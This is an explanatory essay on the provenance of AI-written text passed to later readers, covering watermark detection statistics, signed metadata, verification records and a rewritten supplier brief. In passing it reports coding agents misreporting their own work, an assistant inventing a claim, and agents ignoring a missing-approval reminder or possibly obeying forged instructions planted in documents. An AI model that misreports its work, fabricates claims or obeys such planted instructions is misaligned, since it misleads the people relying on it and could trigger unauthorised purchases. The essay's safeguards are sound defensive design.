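In human writing, about half the tokens should be favoured by chance, so the score should be close to zero. If 60 per cent are favoured in an AI text of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, the score is 2.8, which human writing would reach about once in 350 texts. With 800 tokens, the same share gives a score of 5.7, which human writing would reach roughly once in 100 million texts. A company that scanned 10,000 short emails written by people with a threshold of 2.8 would wrongly flag about 28 of them.

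The European Commission's code requires watermarks in plain text longer than 200 tokens but acknowledges that they may be less reliable if the text isn't very long. It also allows companies to restrict watermark detectors to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators. The finance director may therefore be unable to check the brief for a watermark.

Judging by how they work, the two kinds of mark survive different treatment.

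| What happens to the text | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forwards the whole file | Survives | Survives |
| Someone pastes a long passage elsewhere | Lost | Survives |
| Someone pastes two sentences elsewhere | Lost | Too short to detect reliably |
| Someone edits a few words in the file | No longer matches the content | Slightly weaker |
| Someone prints and scans the file | Lost | Survives if the words stay the same |
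| Another AI system rewrites the text | Lost, though the new system may add its own | Probably lost, though the new system may add its own |

Under the code, marks should withstand paraphrasing and translation as far as technically feasible, but this is a target rather than a test result.

Neither a signature nor a watermark shows that a claim is true. If the assistant gives last year's steel price as the current one, a valid signature confirms only that the assistant produced the document. A watermark can even make a checked text look less reliable than an unchecked one, because rewording a text weakens the mark and checking its prices doesn't.

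Provenance is more useful for tracing where claims came from. A director with two briefs in favour of supplier A should give their agreement less weight if the same model wrote both. But detailed provenance can also reveal personal information. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, told the drafters of the code that people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata, and that companies would treat it inconsistently without clear guidance.

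### Writing down what someone checked

A *verification record* lists which claims someone checked, who checked them and against what. In the brief with a dozen prices, it could be as simple as an invoice number beside each price and the analyst's initials at the end.

Noting the invoice numbers might add five minutes to the analyst's half-hour check. The director and three colleagues could then each open three invoices in about five minutes. Together with the analyst, they would spend 55 minutes instead of the four hours the readers would need on their own.

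A spot check like this is better at exposing careless senders than at finding single mistakes. If one of the twelve prices is wrong, a colleague who checks three at random has a 25 per cent chance of finding it. All four colleagues, choosing independently, have a 68 per cent chance between them. But if the analyst never opened the invoices and six prices are wrong, even one colleague has a 91 per cent chance of finding an error:

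$$1 - \frac{6}{12}\times\frac{5}{11}\times\frac{4}{10} = 0.91.$$

The evidence that such records help is indirect. It comes mainly from the finding that cited sources reduce reliance on wrong answers, and from court cases in which a reader used a case name or page number to discover a fabrication within minutes. A record also has to be accurate, and the coding agents that Yang, He and colleagues studied often misreported their own work. An AI system's claim that it checked something is therefore much less useful than an invoice number that someone can look up.

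Verification records also raise privacy problems. The director may be allowed to see the invoices, but the partner company probably isn't. It could still receive the analyst's statement that the prices match, though it would have to trust the analyst. The record also names a person, who may worry about being blamed for an error the company gave them no time to find.

Checking the brief against records can't show the director what it leaves out. Every price in it may match an invoice even though supplier B's cheaper offer is missing. To spot such an omission, the director needs to know what the analyst asked the assistant to do.

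### Sharing the original conversation

A link to the conversation would show the director the request to "make the case for supplier A", the instruction to ignore delivery times, and any warning the analyst left out. It should help most with one-sided text, which is hardest to detect by checking individual claims.

A link to the conversation still gives the director an incomplete picture. If the analyst tried in three separate conversations and the assistant refused in the first two, a link to the third won't show the refusals. The director also won't see the system instructions or much of what the assistant remembered about the analyst. And the conversation may be forty messages long, which is a lot to read before approving an order.

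The link can also reveal too much. The analyst may have pasted in supplier B's confidential terms, or asked how to present the brief to a director who dislikes detail. People who expect others to read their conversations may stop asking basic questions or admitting doubts, which could make the answers worse.

For most documents, copying the request into the text is probably enough. "I asked an AI assistant to make the case for supplier A" takes a few seconds to read and reveals nothing else from the conversation. The full conversation is worth keeping in case of a dispute, and worth sharing when the decision is expensive and the readers are allowed to see its contents.

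### Putting the context inside the text

People who pass on part of an AI output lose or delete the text around it, so a qualification is safest in the sentence it qualifies. For example, "Supplier A quoted €710 a tonne on 3 December" keeps its date when someone copies it. The date would be lost if the sentence were "Supplier A charges €710 a tonne" and the date appeared only in a note at the end. An AI can include the question, main assumptions, sources and doubts in the same way. Developers can train models to write like this, and until they do, users can ask for it.

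Developers' published rules give their models some reason to make outputs safer for later readers. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that the five values in OpenAI's October revision of the Model Spec include honesty and transparency as well as care. The revision also added guidance on side effects. An earlier update, in August, clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

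This guidance could help later readers if the assistant puts the correction where they will see it. Suppose the analyst's request wrongly assumes that supplier A is the cheapest. If the assistant corrects this in a remark before the brief, only the analyst learns the truth. If it puts the correction in the brief itself, the director will see it too, unless the analyst takes it out.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets later readers give its models instructions. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's models take instructions from the company, developers and users. Anthropic's constitution likewise asks Claude to consider third parties without taking instructions from them. This seems reasonable, because an assistant can't follow instructions from everyone who might read its work. But asking a model to consider later readers does little good when nothing indicates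 that they exist, which is usually the case unless the user mentions them.

Models also don't always follow published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tests this by having a judge model grade the replies of 16 models against three sets of such rules. A similar test for later readers would have to show the judge only the part of each reply that a user is likely to forward.

### Caution for everyone, or a question about the reader?

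A developer could make every answer safe to forward by adding dates, assumptions and caveats. Suppose this adds 60 words to each answer, which take 15 seconds to read. Over 100 answers, users would spend 25 extra minutes reading. If they forward only five of those answers, most of that time is wasted, and they may learn to skip the caveats.

Alternatively, the assistant could ask "Who will read this, and what will they decide?" when a request mentions a report, an email or a brief. If 20 of the 100 requests do, and each answer takes 10 seconds, users spend a little over three minutes in total. The assistant can then add context only where somebody needs it. The experiment by Ryskin and colleagues suggests that even a few words about later readers can change what a model writes.

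Asking users where a text will end up doesn't always work, because they may not know, and some would rather not say that the director will take a sales pitch for a neutral assessment. Asking would also miss ordinary answers that turn out to matter to someone else, like the one about Lena's visa, because nothing in her request suggested a document.

An assistant should probably state a limit for everyone when that takes only a few words, such as "with your German passport" or "at last year's prices". It should probably also ask who will read the output when a request suggests a document that could influence a costly or dangerous decision. Some deployers can tell the assistant who the readers are. A company that puts an assistant in a group channel could give it the list of members, and a hospital can tell its note-taking system that family doctors and pharmacists will read the notes.

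### The supplier brief, rewritten

Suppose the analyst's brief contains this paragraph:

> Supplier A is the clear choice for our steel. It charges €710 a tonne and delivers early, and we have found it easy to work with.

The finance director and the purchasing agent could both use this version better:

> This is the case for supplier A, not a comparison of suppliers. I asked an AI assistant to argue for A and edited its draft on 3 December 2026. Supplier A quotes €710 a tonne for 200 tonnes, or €142,000 in total, until 18 December (quotation A-118, which I checked). I checked the delivery notes for four orders, all from summer 2025, and A delivered three of them early. I have no current price from supplier B. I ignored delivery times because our warehouse is full until spring. The order is not approved. It must wait until the finance director has seen a current quotation from supplier B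 and approved the purchase in the purchasing system.

The director now knows that the text is one-sided and which claims the analyst checked, and can see that the obvious next step is to get a price from supplier B. The plant manager who needs steel in January can see that the brief does not cover delivery times. The line about supplier A being easy to work with is gone, because the assistant made it up and nobody in the company could confirm it.

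The purchasing agent gets a quantity, a price, an expiry date and a condition it can test. The instruction not to order matters because agents in the tests by Sun and colleagues mostly ignored a reminder that an approval was missing but obeyed an explicit instruction to stop. But an agent that obeys instructions in documents could also obey a forged instruction to buy, so the company should let a document stop an order but never authorise one. The purchasing system should also check for the director's approval, in case another agent's summary drops the last sentence.

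The new paragraph is more than four times as long as the old one and takes perhaps 25 seconds more to read, which is little for a €142,000 purchase but too much for a box of printer paper. It also depends on the analyst's honesty, because an analyst could claim to have checked quotation A-118 without opening it, though anyone with access to the file could find out in a minute.
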